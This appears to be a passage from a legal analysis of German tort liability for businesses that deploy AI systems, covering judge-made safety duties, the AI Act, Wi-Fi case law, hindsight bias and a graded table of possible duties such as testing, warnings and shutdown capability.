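The starting date will also cause disputes. A chatbot that went online in spring 2026 remains under the old 1989 Act, and lawyers argued over whether that Act treated software as a product. If the provider replaces the underlying model in 2027, a claimant can argue that the provider has put a new product on the market. The bill supports this argument for substantial changes, but a routine update is unlikely to count.

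### A statutory model: the supervisor of a driverless car

The Road Traffic Act has had rules for driverless vehicles since 2021 (§§ 1d ff.). Such a vehicle may operate only in an approved area. When it reaches the limits of its abilities, it must enter a "minimal-risk condition", which normally means stopping in as safe a place as possible with its hazard lights on.

The keeper must also provide technical supervision by a person who can deactivate the vehicle from outside and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The supervisor need not watch the vehicle constantly but must deactivate it without delay when it signals that this is necessary. If the radio link fails, the vehicle must stop safely by itself. The keeper must maintain the systems and, when something goes wrong, store data such as the vehicle's position, its software version and any outside commands. An implementing ordinance also requires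 a check before each day's operation and a full inspection every 90 days.

A court looking for a standard for the heating contractor's agent would find much of it here. The boiler could fall back to a safe temperature if the agent fails or loses its connection, an alarm could reach a named person with the power to cut the agent off, and the system could record its commands. These precautions are meant for systems that act on the physical world unattended, as the contractor's agent does. They fit a chatbot on a shop's website less well, though a working off switch makes sense there too.

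The Reichsgericht took a similar step in 1902, when it reasoned from liability for collapsing buildings to liability for rotten trees. A deployer could object that parliament regulated driverless cars but not boilers, and that the rules for cars come as a package with official approval, compulsory insurance and the keeper's strict liability. A court cannot copy the approval or insurance requirements, but it can ask whether a careful heating contractor would have used precautions that have been available for years in a more demanding field, provided an expert confirms that they suit boilers and cost a reasonable amount.

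### Does following the statute satisfy the duty?

Complying with legislation does not by itself generally satisfy the safety duty. German courts treat safety rules in statutes and regulations as a minimum, and the duty can require more if the particular danger calls for it. A car-wash operator had to tell customers how to behave even though it complied with the recognised rules of technology, and the managers in the leather-spray case could not rely on the authorities' view that milder measures were enough.

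Article 26(3) of the AI Act supports the same conclusion, because it leaves deployers' other obligations under EU and national law unaffected. A hospital that trained its radiologists and kept every log has still been careless if it did nothing when its own figures showed that they approved nearly everything the scan tool proposed.

If a business complied with a specific rule that addresses exactly the danger that caused the injury, and the circumstances were not unusual, a judge will often accept that a careful business would have relied on the rule. Article 26 is too general to give deployers much of this protection. It requires monitoring but does not specify, for example, how many scans a hospital must check, so a court must still decide that.

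The defence is stronger when the law left the deployer no choice. The bill for the Product Liability Act would exempt a manufacturer if the defect exists because the product meets legal requirements (§ 9). The same should hold for the safety duty, since nobody can fairly expect a business to break the law. For example, a pharmacy is not careless for lacking conversations that data protection law required it to delete.

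The harder case is a statute that requires something dangerous. Article 26 requires the hospital to suspend a system that may endanger patients, but an immediate stop could leave a stroke patient at the end of the queue. Reading "suspend" to allow an orderly handover to doctors would avoid the conflict and fit Article 14, under which a system should halt in a safe state.

Breaching the statute usually hurts the deployer more than compliance helps it. If a deployer ignored a rule meant to prevent the injury that occurred, a court will tend to infer that it was careless, as with a departure from a DIN standard. A hospital also breaks the law if it forgets to register a system when the AI Act requires registration, but that would not cause a stroke to be missed, so it would not support the same inference.

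The duty to keep logs may matter most in court. The pharmacy could delete conversations after thirty days without blame because no rule required it to create evidence. Once Article 26 applies, a hospital that deletes a high-risk system's logs after thirty days breaches a statutory duty, and a patient can argue that it obstructed the evidence. The hospital's best answer is that the logs exist for tracing and monitoring the system, not to help claimants. Despite a similar objection, German judges eased the burden of proof for patients whose doctors had kept poor records.

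### Is the AI Act a protective statute?

If Article 26 is a protective statute, a breach can give victims a claim under § 823(2), possibly for purely financial loss. To decide whether a rule is a protective statute, the BGH asks whether it is intended to protect individuals, not only the public, against the kind of harm that occurred. It also asks whether a damages claim would fit the liability system as a whole.

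Supporters can cite Article 1 of the AI Act, which lists protecting health, safety and fundamental rights among the Act's purposes. Several of its duties also benefit identifiable people. A patient benefits when a trained person oversees the software that ranks her scan, and a job applicant benefits when an employer uses suitable data. Supporters can also point out that parliament expressly ruled out civil liability for breaches of the Supply Chain Act but included no such clause in the KI-MIG.

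Opponents regard the AI Act as product safety and market regulation that public authorities enforce. It provides for complaints and fines but not for damages. The Commission also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which suggests that it did not expect the AI Act to create claims by itself. The KI-MIG's silence on civil liability is less significant than it seems, because the law was limited from the start to authorities, innovation and fines. If every breach led to liability for financial loss, courts would undo the Civil Code drafters' choice to limit such liability.

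The diesel cases show why relying on the opponents' view is risky. In May 2020 the BGH held that the EU rules on approving car models did not protect buyers against an unwanted purchase, so buyers could not claim for it under § 823(2). In March 2023 the European Court of Justice, which has the final say on the purpose of EU rules, held that these rules did protect individual buyers (C-100/21). Three months later the BGH allowed buyers to recover 5 to 15% of the purchase price even if the manufacturer had only been negligent (VIa ZR 335/21).

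A court would probably decide provision by provision whether the AI Act's deployer duties count as protective laws under § 823(2). The duties to follow instructions, assign competent overseers and suspend a dangerous system are specific enough, and protect patients directly enough, to qualify where someone's health is at stake. The duties to register and to cooperate with authorities should not qualify. For physical injury, the classification would make little difference, because § 823(1) already covers the injury and the breach already suggests carelessness.

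A statutory duty would matter far more where the loss is purely financial. Suppose a bank feeds outdated records into a high-risk credit-scoring system, and a woman with a sound income is refused a loan and pays €3,000 more for one elsewhere. She cannot recover that loss under ordinary negligence law. If the AI Act's duty to use suitable input data is meant to protect her finances, she could claim the €3,000 from the bank. Annex III of the Act covers credit scoring partly because it affects people's access to money, which supports her claim. The bank would reply that the duty is meant to prevent discrimination and poor data across many applicants, not to protect one person's interest payments. She might also have a claim for damages under Article 82 of the GDPR, so a court could avoid deciding whether the AI Act duty protects her finances.

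### Does EU law stop courts from adding duties?

A deployer could argue that the AI Act leaves German courts no room to add duties of their own. According to its first recital, the Act prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI unless it expressly authorises them to. The argument sounds strongest for systems that are not high-risk, since the EU legislators deliberately imposed few duties on those who deploy them. On this view, a German judge who requires a shop to test its chatbot adds a burden that the legislators decided against.

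In the publishers' case against Google, LG München I held that the AI Act, so far as it already applied, did not govern the publishers' claim, because it offered only a complaint to the supervisory authority. Citing recital 170, the court said this complaint left existing remedies under EU and national law untouched. It also held that the Digital Services Act does not displace German injunction claims, because the Act's liability privileges still allow court orders to end or prevent an infringement.

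The remark supports the view that the judge-made duty survives, but it is brief. A regional court made it in interim proceedings about an injunction for reputational harm, so the judges did not consider whether a court may prescribe precautions in a damages case. The court also overlooked the right to an explanation under Article 86, though that right would not have helped the publishers. Although the court held the Act inapplicable, it used the Act's definition of a provider when it attributed the overview to Google. Other courts will probably also take terms and standards from the Act, even where it does not apply.

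The better arguments against preemption come from the AI Act itself and the nature of the safety duty. Article 26(3) preserves other national obligations even for high-risk systems, which the Act regulates most closely. It would be odd if national law protected a shop with an unregulated chatbot more than a hospital using a high-risk system. The safety duty is also not specific to AI. A court that holds the shop liable applies the same rule it would apply to a slippery floor, and the AI Act is not understood to permit careless injury.

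The argument for preemption would be stronger if German judges invented a strict liability only for AI. Separately, EU product liability law fully harmonises manufacturers' no-fault liability, so member states may not make it stricter. In 2011, however, the European Court of Justice allowed French law to hold a hospital liable without fault after a heated mattress burned a patient during surgery (C-495/10). It did so because the hospital had used the mattress to provide a service and was not its manufacturer, as long as the manufacturer could still be liable too. The judgment concerned the old directive, but its reasoning should also apply under the new one. EU product liability law would then not prevent a German court from treating a hospital's AI system like a member of staff, and the objection that only parliament may introduce strict liability would have to rest on German law.

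## How predictable judge-made safety duties are

A business that plans to use an AI system in Germany may want to know whether it must take precautions to protect strangers, which ones, and whether it would win if someone sued. Lawyers can predict very reliably that a duty exists. Since 1902 the courts have extended this duty from trees to stairs, vaccines and online marketplaces, and a court that exempted chatbots would have to explain what makes them different. How well lawyers can predict what the duty requires depends on how many cases about similar accidents the courts have already decided.

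The outcome of a single case is the hardest to predict, because it also depends on witnesses, experts and the weight that particular judges give to each fact. In the poplar case, the appeal court disagreed with the courts below and above it about the same broken branch. Such disagreement also occurs outside safety duties. In *Ergebnisbericht Studie juristisches Urteilsverhalten*, a study published by the law faculty of the Freie Universität Berlin, 60% of respondents thought the auditor in a real case had knowingly accepted the risk of certifying false accounts, while the Oberlandesgericht Köln had found only gross negligence.

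### Snow and ice

Winter clearance shows how precise a judge-made duty can become. Town by-laws typically require pavements to be clear from about 7 a.m. to 8 p.m. on working days, with a later start on Sundays, and the courts expect much the same hours. The cleared strip must be wide enough for two pedestrians to pass, usually 1 to 1.5 metres. After a snowfall, the person responsible has a reasonable time to begin, and must grit again once the first grit has lost its effect.

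The courts have also settled where the duty ends. In February 2018 the BGH dismissed a claim against a Munich landlord by a man who had slipped just outside the front door (VIII ZR 255/16). The city had cleared the public pavement, but not right up to the doorstep. The court held that the landlord did not have to clear beyond the property line, and the judges thought a pedestrian could cross the narrow uncleared strip with care.

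A caretaker can plan a working day around these rules, and an insurer can price the risk. AI deployers cannot count on the conditions that made the rules this precise. People slip on ice every year, so the courts have heard the same dispute repeatedly since 1903. Weather records make the facts fairly easy to establish. Much of the detail also comes from town by-laws rather than from judges. Even so, the BGH did not settle the rule for zebra crossings until 2015.

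### Open Wi-Fi

The law on open Wi-Fi networks began with a man who was on holiday in September 2006 when somebody used his home connection to share a song. *BGH Finds WLAN Operator Liable* (Schweda, 2010) reports that the regional court in Frankfurt largely found for the music company that sued him, but the appeal court found for the man. On 12 May 2010 the BGH refused damages because nobody had proved that he had shared the song or deliberately helped. It still granted an injunction because he had kept the manufacturer's 16-digit password, although his encryption was good enough for 2006. The court held that private households must take the security measures that are usual when they buy the router.

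The ruling established that a duty existed, but people soon disagreed about what it required. In March 2012 the Federal Constitutional Court observed that the 2010 judgment had plainly not settled whether people must check how relatives use their connection. The BGH answered in instalments:

- Parents of a normally developed 13-year-old who generally obeys them need only explain that file sharing is illegal and forbid it, according to the BGH's *Haftung für Kinder bei Filesharing* (2012).
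- Account holders need not instruct or watch adult relatives without a specific reason (January 2014).
- A factory password is acceptable after all if the manufacturer gave each device its own (November 2016).

Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2018) list further BGH judgments on file sharing from October 2016, March 2017 and July 2018.

Cafés and hotels faced a different uncertainty, and many responded by not offering open Wi-Fi. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Telemediengesetzes* (2015), a bill, noted that public Wi-Fi was far less common in Germany than in many other countries. Parliament's amendment took effect on 27 July 2016 and was meant to let operators share their Wi-Fi without fear of liability, according to the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Dritten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Telemediengesetzes* (2017). Seven weeks later, the European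 Court of Justice ruled in *McFadden* (C-484/14) that a shopkeeper owed no damages for what strangers did on his network, but that a court could order him to protect it with a password.

Parliament tried again with a change that took effect on 13 October 2017. Rights holders can no longer demand an injunction, damages or the cost of warning letters from those who merely provide internet access. They can only ask for specific information to be blocked, and only if they have no other remedy and the block is reasonable and proportionate.

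The BGH considered the new law in *Dead Island* (2018). The defendant ran five public hotspots and two exit points for Tor, a network that hides its users' identities. In January 2013 someone shared a computer game through his connection. But for the costs of the warning letter, the court applied the old law and ordered him to pay €651.80. Under that law, it held, private operators had needed a password from the start, while commercial operators had needed one only after a report of an infringement, because an earlier duty would have made their business disproportionately difficult. The defendant had already received two warnings in 2011, and telling users that illegal use was unwelcome did not relieve him of liability.

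The 2017 law had removed the injunction, so the BGH sent that part of the case back to let the publisher ask for a block instead. But the judges held that a court could still order a password as a form of blocking, since the statute's ban on requiring passwords covered only administrative authorities. In an extreme case, a court could order a complete shutdown.

This did not settle matters either. DW's *Top German court clears way for free Wi-Fi* reports that many businesses stayed wary even after 2017. In an evaluation by the Bundesregierung (2019), access providers described only slight relief because they thought the uncertainty had merely shifted to which measures a court might order. In December 2019 the Bundesrat, the upper chamber, called for a revision that would provide legal certainty in its *Bericht der Bundesregierung zum Dritten Gesetz zur Änderung des Telemediengesetzes* (2019).

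The effect of this uncertainty is harder to measure. The German government blamed liability for part of the shortage of open networks but had no reliable count of hotspots. In a survey, 84% of hotspot users said that public Wi-Fi had spread in the previous two years, but those consulted disagreed about whether the new law or growing demand was responsible. The sequence of events is clearer evidence. The courts established the basic duty in one judgment but needed at least eight years to work out its content, and two statutes did not end the argument.

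AI deployers are closer to the Wi-Fi operators than to the caretaker. Their technology changes, their situations vary, and a small business may drop a useful service rather than pay for a lawsuit that would clarify the law. But deployers can test and change their own system's output, whereas the café owner was held responsible for what strangers did. Because they have this control, they cannot easily claim the leniency that commercial operators received before the first report.

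### New case law and past conduct

Parliament normally imposes new duties only for the future, and the constitution largely forbids it from attaching new burdens to completed events. Courts, however, apply the duties they develop to events that happened before the judgment. In 2010 the BGH ruled on what a man should have done in 2006, and in 2026 the Hamm judges ruled on how the clinic should have prepared a chatbot that was already online in April 2025.

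In legal theory, the court in such cases states what reasonable care already required rather than creating a new duty. The Federal Constitutional Court accepts this even when judges change their minds, provided they give adequate reasons and the change stays within a foreseeable development. People can at most rely on settled, long-standing case law. Deployers have none to rely on, because no such line of cases has ever allowed a business to leave a chatbot untested.

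The effect is milder than it sounds, because judges must apply the standards of the time. The BGH did not blame the Frankfurt man for encryption that had become outdated by 2010. But he had probably never heard that keeping a long factory password could be a breach of duty, and the 2016 ruling suggests that he might have won if each router of that type had come with its own password.

A defendant can try to escape damages by pleading an unavoidable mistake of law, but the excuse is narrow. The defendant must have examined the legal position carefully, taken advice where necessary, and had no reason to expect that a court might disagree. Anyone who knows that the law is unsettled and chooses the convenient reading bears the risk of being wrong. In the diesel litigation, the BGH said in 2023 that a carmaker could rely on the excuse if the competent authority had approved the disputed device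 or would have approved it.

No authority approves a hardware chain's chatbot, so the chain cannot cite official approval as an excuse for not knowing about a safety duty. It could hardly have been unaware of the risk either, since lawyers have written so much about liability for AI. Not knowing about the duty might be an excuse if the BGH had held for years that, say, one test before launch was enough, and then demanded more of a deployer that had relied on those rulings. Even then, the excuse would not work against an injunction.

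### Judging a precaution after the accident

A court judges a precaution only after someone has been hurt, but it is supposed to do so from the defendant's position before the harm. Knötzl, Schacherreiter and Schopper (2017), in *Der Rückschaufehler bei der richterlichen Urteilsfindung im Schadenersatzprozess*, an article on Austrian law, point out that this matters most where no statute prescribes the conduct, as with safety duties. The court then has to decide what was right in that situation, and the fact that harm followed is generally no sign that it was foreseeable.

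Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether people can do this. They gave 76 Stanford students evidence about a city with a new drawbridge. Paying an operator to watch the bridge in winter would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would cause $1 million of damage, so the precaution was worth its cost if the chance of a flood exceeded 10% a year. Some students decided in advance whether the city should pay for the operator. Others heard almost the same evidence, presented as a trial after a flood, and decided whether the city had been negligent.

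Of the students who decided in advance, 24% (6 of 25) wanted the precaution. Of those who decided after the flood, 56.9% (29 of 51) found that the city should have taken it. The judge reminded some students in the second group that hindsight is always perfect and asked them to imagine other ways events could have gone. This made almost no difference, as 56.0% found the city liable with the reminder and 57.7% without it.

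The participants were students who decided alone and weren't told which side had the burden of proof, which may have exaggerated the effect. In *Hindsight Bias als fachübergreifendes Problem*, Falk warns against drawing conclusions about judges from students who take part for a little money and chocolate. Some studies find that experts are less prone to the bias, while others find little difference.

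However, Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises a 2016 experiment by Oeberst and Goeckenjan with 84 German judges. Those who knew how a criminal case had ended thought the harm more foreseeable and found negligence more often than those who did not. The judges were 31 on average, and more experienced ones might do better, but the result makes it hard to argue that legal training removes hindsight bias.

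Knowing the outcome can make a judgment more accurate. *Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the Columbia Law Review, argues that a bad result can be real evidence of a bad decision. The evidence is stronger the more carelessness raises the risk. Suppose that half of all deployers are careless, that a careful one has a 1% chance of an accident in a year, and that a careless one has a 10% chance. An accident then raises the probability that its deployer was careless from 50% to 91%. If the careless deployer's risk is only 1.2%, the probability rises only to 55%. One strange answer from a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that its deployer was careless, and the same wrong answer to ten customers is much stronger evidence.

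Deployers who expect harsh judgments may also take excessive care. Bigus and Georgiou's *How to Design Auditor Liability When Judges Suffer from Hindsight Bias* shows this for auditors in a mathematical model. Similarly, a pharmacy could have staff read all 100,000 of its chatbot's answers, or give up the chatbot even though it helps more people than it harms.

Falk notes that in 2005 parliament protected company directors against judgments in hindsight. A director does not breach a duty to the company by taking a business decision that could reasonably be thought well informed and in the company's interest. Courts are unlikely to copy this rule for deployers, because injured strangers have not entrusted their safety to a deployer in the way shareholders entrust their money to a director. Falk's simpler remedy is for deployers to write down their expectations beforehand. A dated note on the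 risks the pharmacy considered, and why it chose the filter, gives a judge evidence to weigh against the fact that an accident happened. The note will count against the pharmacy if it lists a danger that the pharmacy then ignored.

### Late cases and hidden ones

Courts cannot set a safety duty until someone has been hurt, has sued and has pursued the case to judgment. The BGH ruled on the song shared in September 2006 three years and eight months later, and on the computer game shared in January 2013 five and a half years later. By the time it decides a case about a chatbot from 2026, the provider will probably have replaced the underlying model several times. A ruling on how to test or how to handle complaints will still be useful, but one on a particular kind of filter may not be.

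Most disputes never produce a ruling. Kamin and Rachlinski note that the vast majority of American civil suits settle before trial. German insurers settle many injury claims too, usually on confidential terms, so the next deployer learns nothing from the accident.

Settlements in the BGH were a particular problem because a company that expected to lose could settle with one claimant and avoid a precedent affecting thousands. Since 31 October 2024, the BGH has been able to designate a case as a leading case if its questions matter for many others. If the parties then settle, the judges can still publish their answers to those questions. The court used this procedure at once for a data leak at Facebook. The procedure helps only with disputes that reach the BGH, and a single family poisoned by a wrong chatbot answer is unlikely to have thousands of parallel claims.

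### Rules and standards

In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the American legal scholar Louis Kaplow compares precise laws, which he calls rules, with vague ones, which he calls standards. A rule, such as a speed limit, specifies in advance what people must do. A standard, such as a ban on driving at excessive speed, leaves courts to decide afterwards. A rule takes more work to write but is easier to follow and enforce. A standard is easier to write, but the people it covers must guess what it requires or pay for advice, and courts must do more work to apply it. Kaplow concludes that rules suit conduct that is common and similar from case to case, and standards suit conduct that is rare or varied.

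Suppose writing a good rule on testing shop chatbots costs €1 million, and each shop spends €100 finding out what to do under the rule and €500 under the standard. The rule pays for itself once 2,500 shops use it. If it goes out of date after two years, it pays for itself only if 2,500 shops use it in that time.

On this view the snow cases are a success, because the judges started with a standard and their precedents gradually turned it into something like a rule. Complaint handling and tests before launch could develop the same way, since many deployers face much the same task. The right number of sample answers varies more and changes with each generation of models.

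Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, goes further and prefers the general law of fraud, contract and tort to most new legislation on AI. In his account, new technologies since the printing press have provoked wonder, then fear, then statutes that protect established companies and become outdated. He argues that lawmakers cannot know enough about a fast-moving technology to write detailed rules for it, whereas judges can adapt old principles one case at a time.

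German experience supports part of this. Courts in Hamm and Munich applied older law to AI-generated text while EU legislators were postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties. The Act's term "monitor" is about as vague as a judge-made standard would be. Germany's 2016 Wi-Fi law was out of date within seven weeks.

But the Wi-Fi story also counts against Dickinson, who writes about American law. Judges applying general principles created the burden on café owners, and parliament had to pass a statute to remove it. Judges can adapt the law only in response to the cases they receive. In May and June 2026, courts in Munich and Berlin reached opposite results about Google's AI summaries a few days apart, in different fields of law, and a pharmacy can't learn from either judgment how many answers it should check. General tort law also can't help the visitor who lost money on a heat pump, as long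 as the courts respect the Civil Code's limits.

### How far judges may go

Article 20(3) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, binds the courts to "law and justice". In 1973 the Federal Constitutional Court relied on the word "justice" in a case about a magazine that had printed an invented interview with Soraya, the former wife of the Shah of Iran. The civil courts had awarded her money for the violation of her personality right, although the Civil Code allowed compensation for non-financial harm only in listed cases. The Constitutional Court accepted the award, holding that judges may develop the law where statutes have left a gap or become outdated.

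Judges may not replace a decision that parliament has clearly made. In 2011 the Constitutional Court rejected the BGH's method of calculating maintenance after divorce because it substituted the judges' own model for the legislature's. In 2015 the Constitutional Court rejected a duty that the civil courts had derived from the principle of good faith. They had required a mother to name her sexual partners so that a man who had paid for a child that was not his could find the biological father. The court held that so serious an intrusion into her private life needed a clearer basis in statute. Judges have less room to create a duty the more heavily it burdens someone's fundamental rights.

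A duty to test a chatbot is safe from this objection because § 823(1) uses open words such as "negligently", which parliament left to the courts to interpret, and because the duty protects life and health, which the constitution also protects. General strict liability for AI would be much more vulnerable, and so would negligence liability for every financial loss. A judge-made duty to store all conversations would fall in between, since it would burden the customers whose medical questions the pharmacy would have to keep.

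The wording of a statute limits courts less when the statute has to comply with EU law. The 2017 provision on blocking mentioned only Wi-Fi operators. In *Dead Island* the BGH also applied it to operators of wired connections, because EU law required some remedy against them and parliament had meant to comply. The new Product Liability Act also implements an EU directive, so courts could similarly extend a narrow phrase that a deployer relies on.

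### Six possible duties

The table grades duties that a court might impose on an AI deployer to protect people's health or property. "Likely" means a court could reach the duty by applying existing decisions to new facts. "Open" means it would have to choose between competing analogies. "Unlikely" means it would have to go against an existing decision or create the duty with almost no precedent. For purely financial loss in tort, every duty would be graded "unlikely".

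| Duty | Grade | Closest precedent | What would change the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test obvious and dangerous questions before launch | Likely | Cosmetic clinic, Hamm 2026 | The BGH rejecting the Hamm court's remarks on precautions |
| Act on a specific report | Likely | Taxi importer, 1940; eBay, 2007 | Almost nothing; the Künast case may affect how widely to search |
| Monitor actively by sampling answers | Open | Fungicides, 1981; furniture store, 2022 | A recognised technical standard with sample sizes |
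| Warn specifically of remaining dangers | Likely | Sweet tea, 1991; car wash, 2018 | Proof that users already know the particular danger |
| Keep logs of conversations | Unlikely | Mineral-water bottle, 1992 (against); medical records (for) | A court extending the medical rule |
| Be able to shut the system down | Open | Leather spray, 1990; care home, 2021 | An injury that went on because nobody could stop the system |

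The grade for logs applies to ordinary chatbots, since the AI Act will itself require deployers of high-risk systems to keep them.

A duty to monitor actively would become likely for a hospital or pharmacy sooner than for a paint shop. A published industry guideline could be a faster way than a lawsuit to settle how many AI answers a deployer should check, as the landscaping society's guidelines were for tree inspections.

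The duty to be able to shut an agent down is already close to "likely" if the agent can scald a tenant. The grade matters less for a website chatbot.
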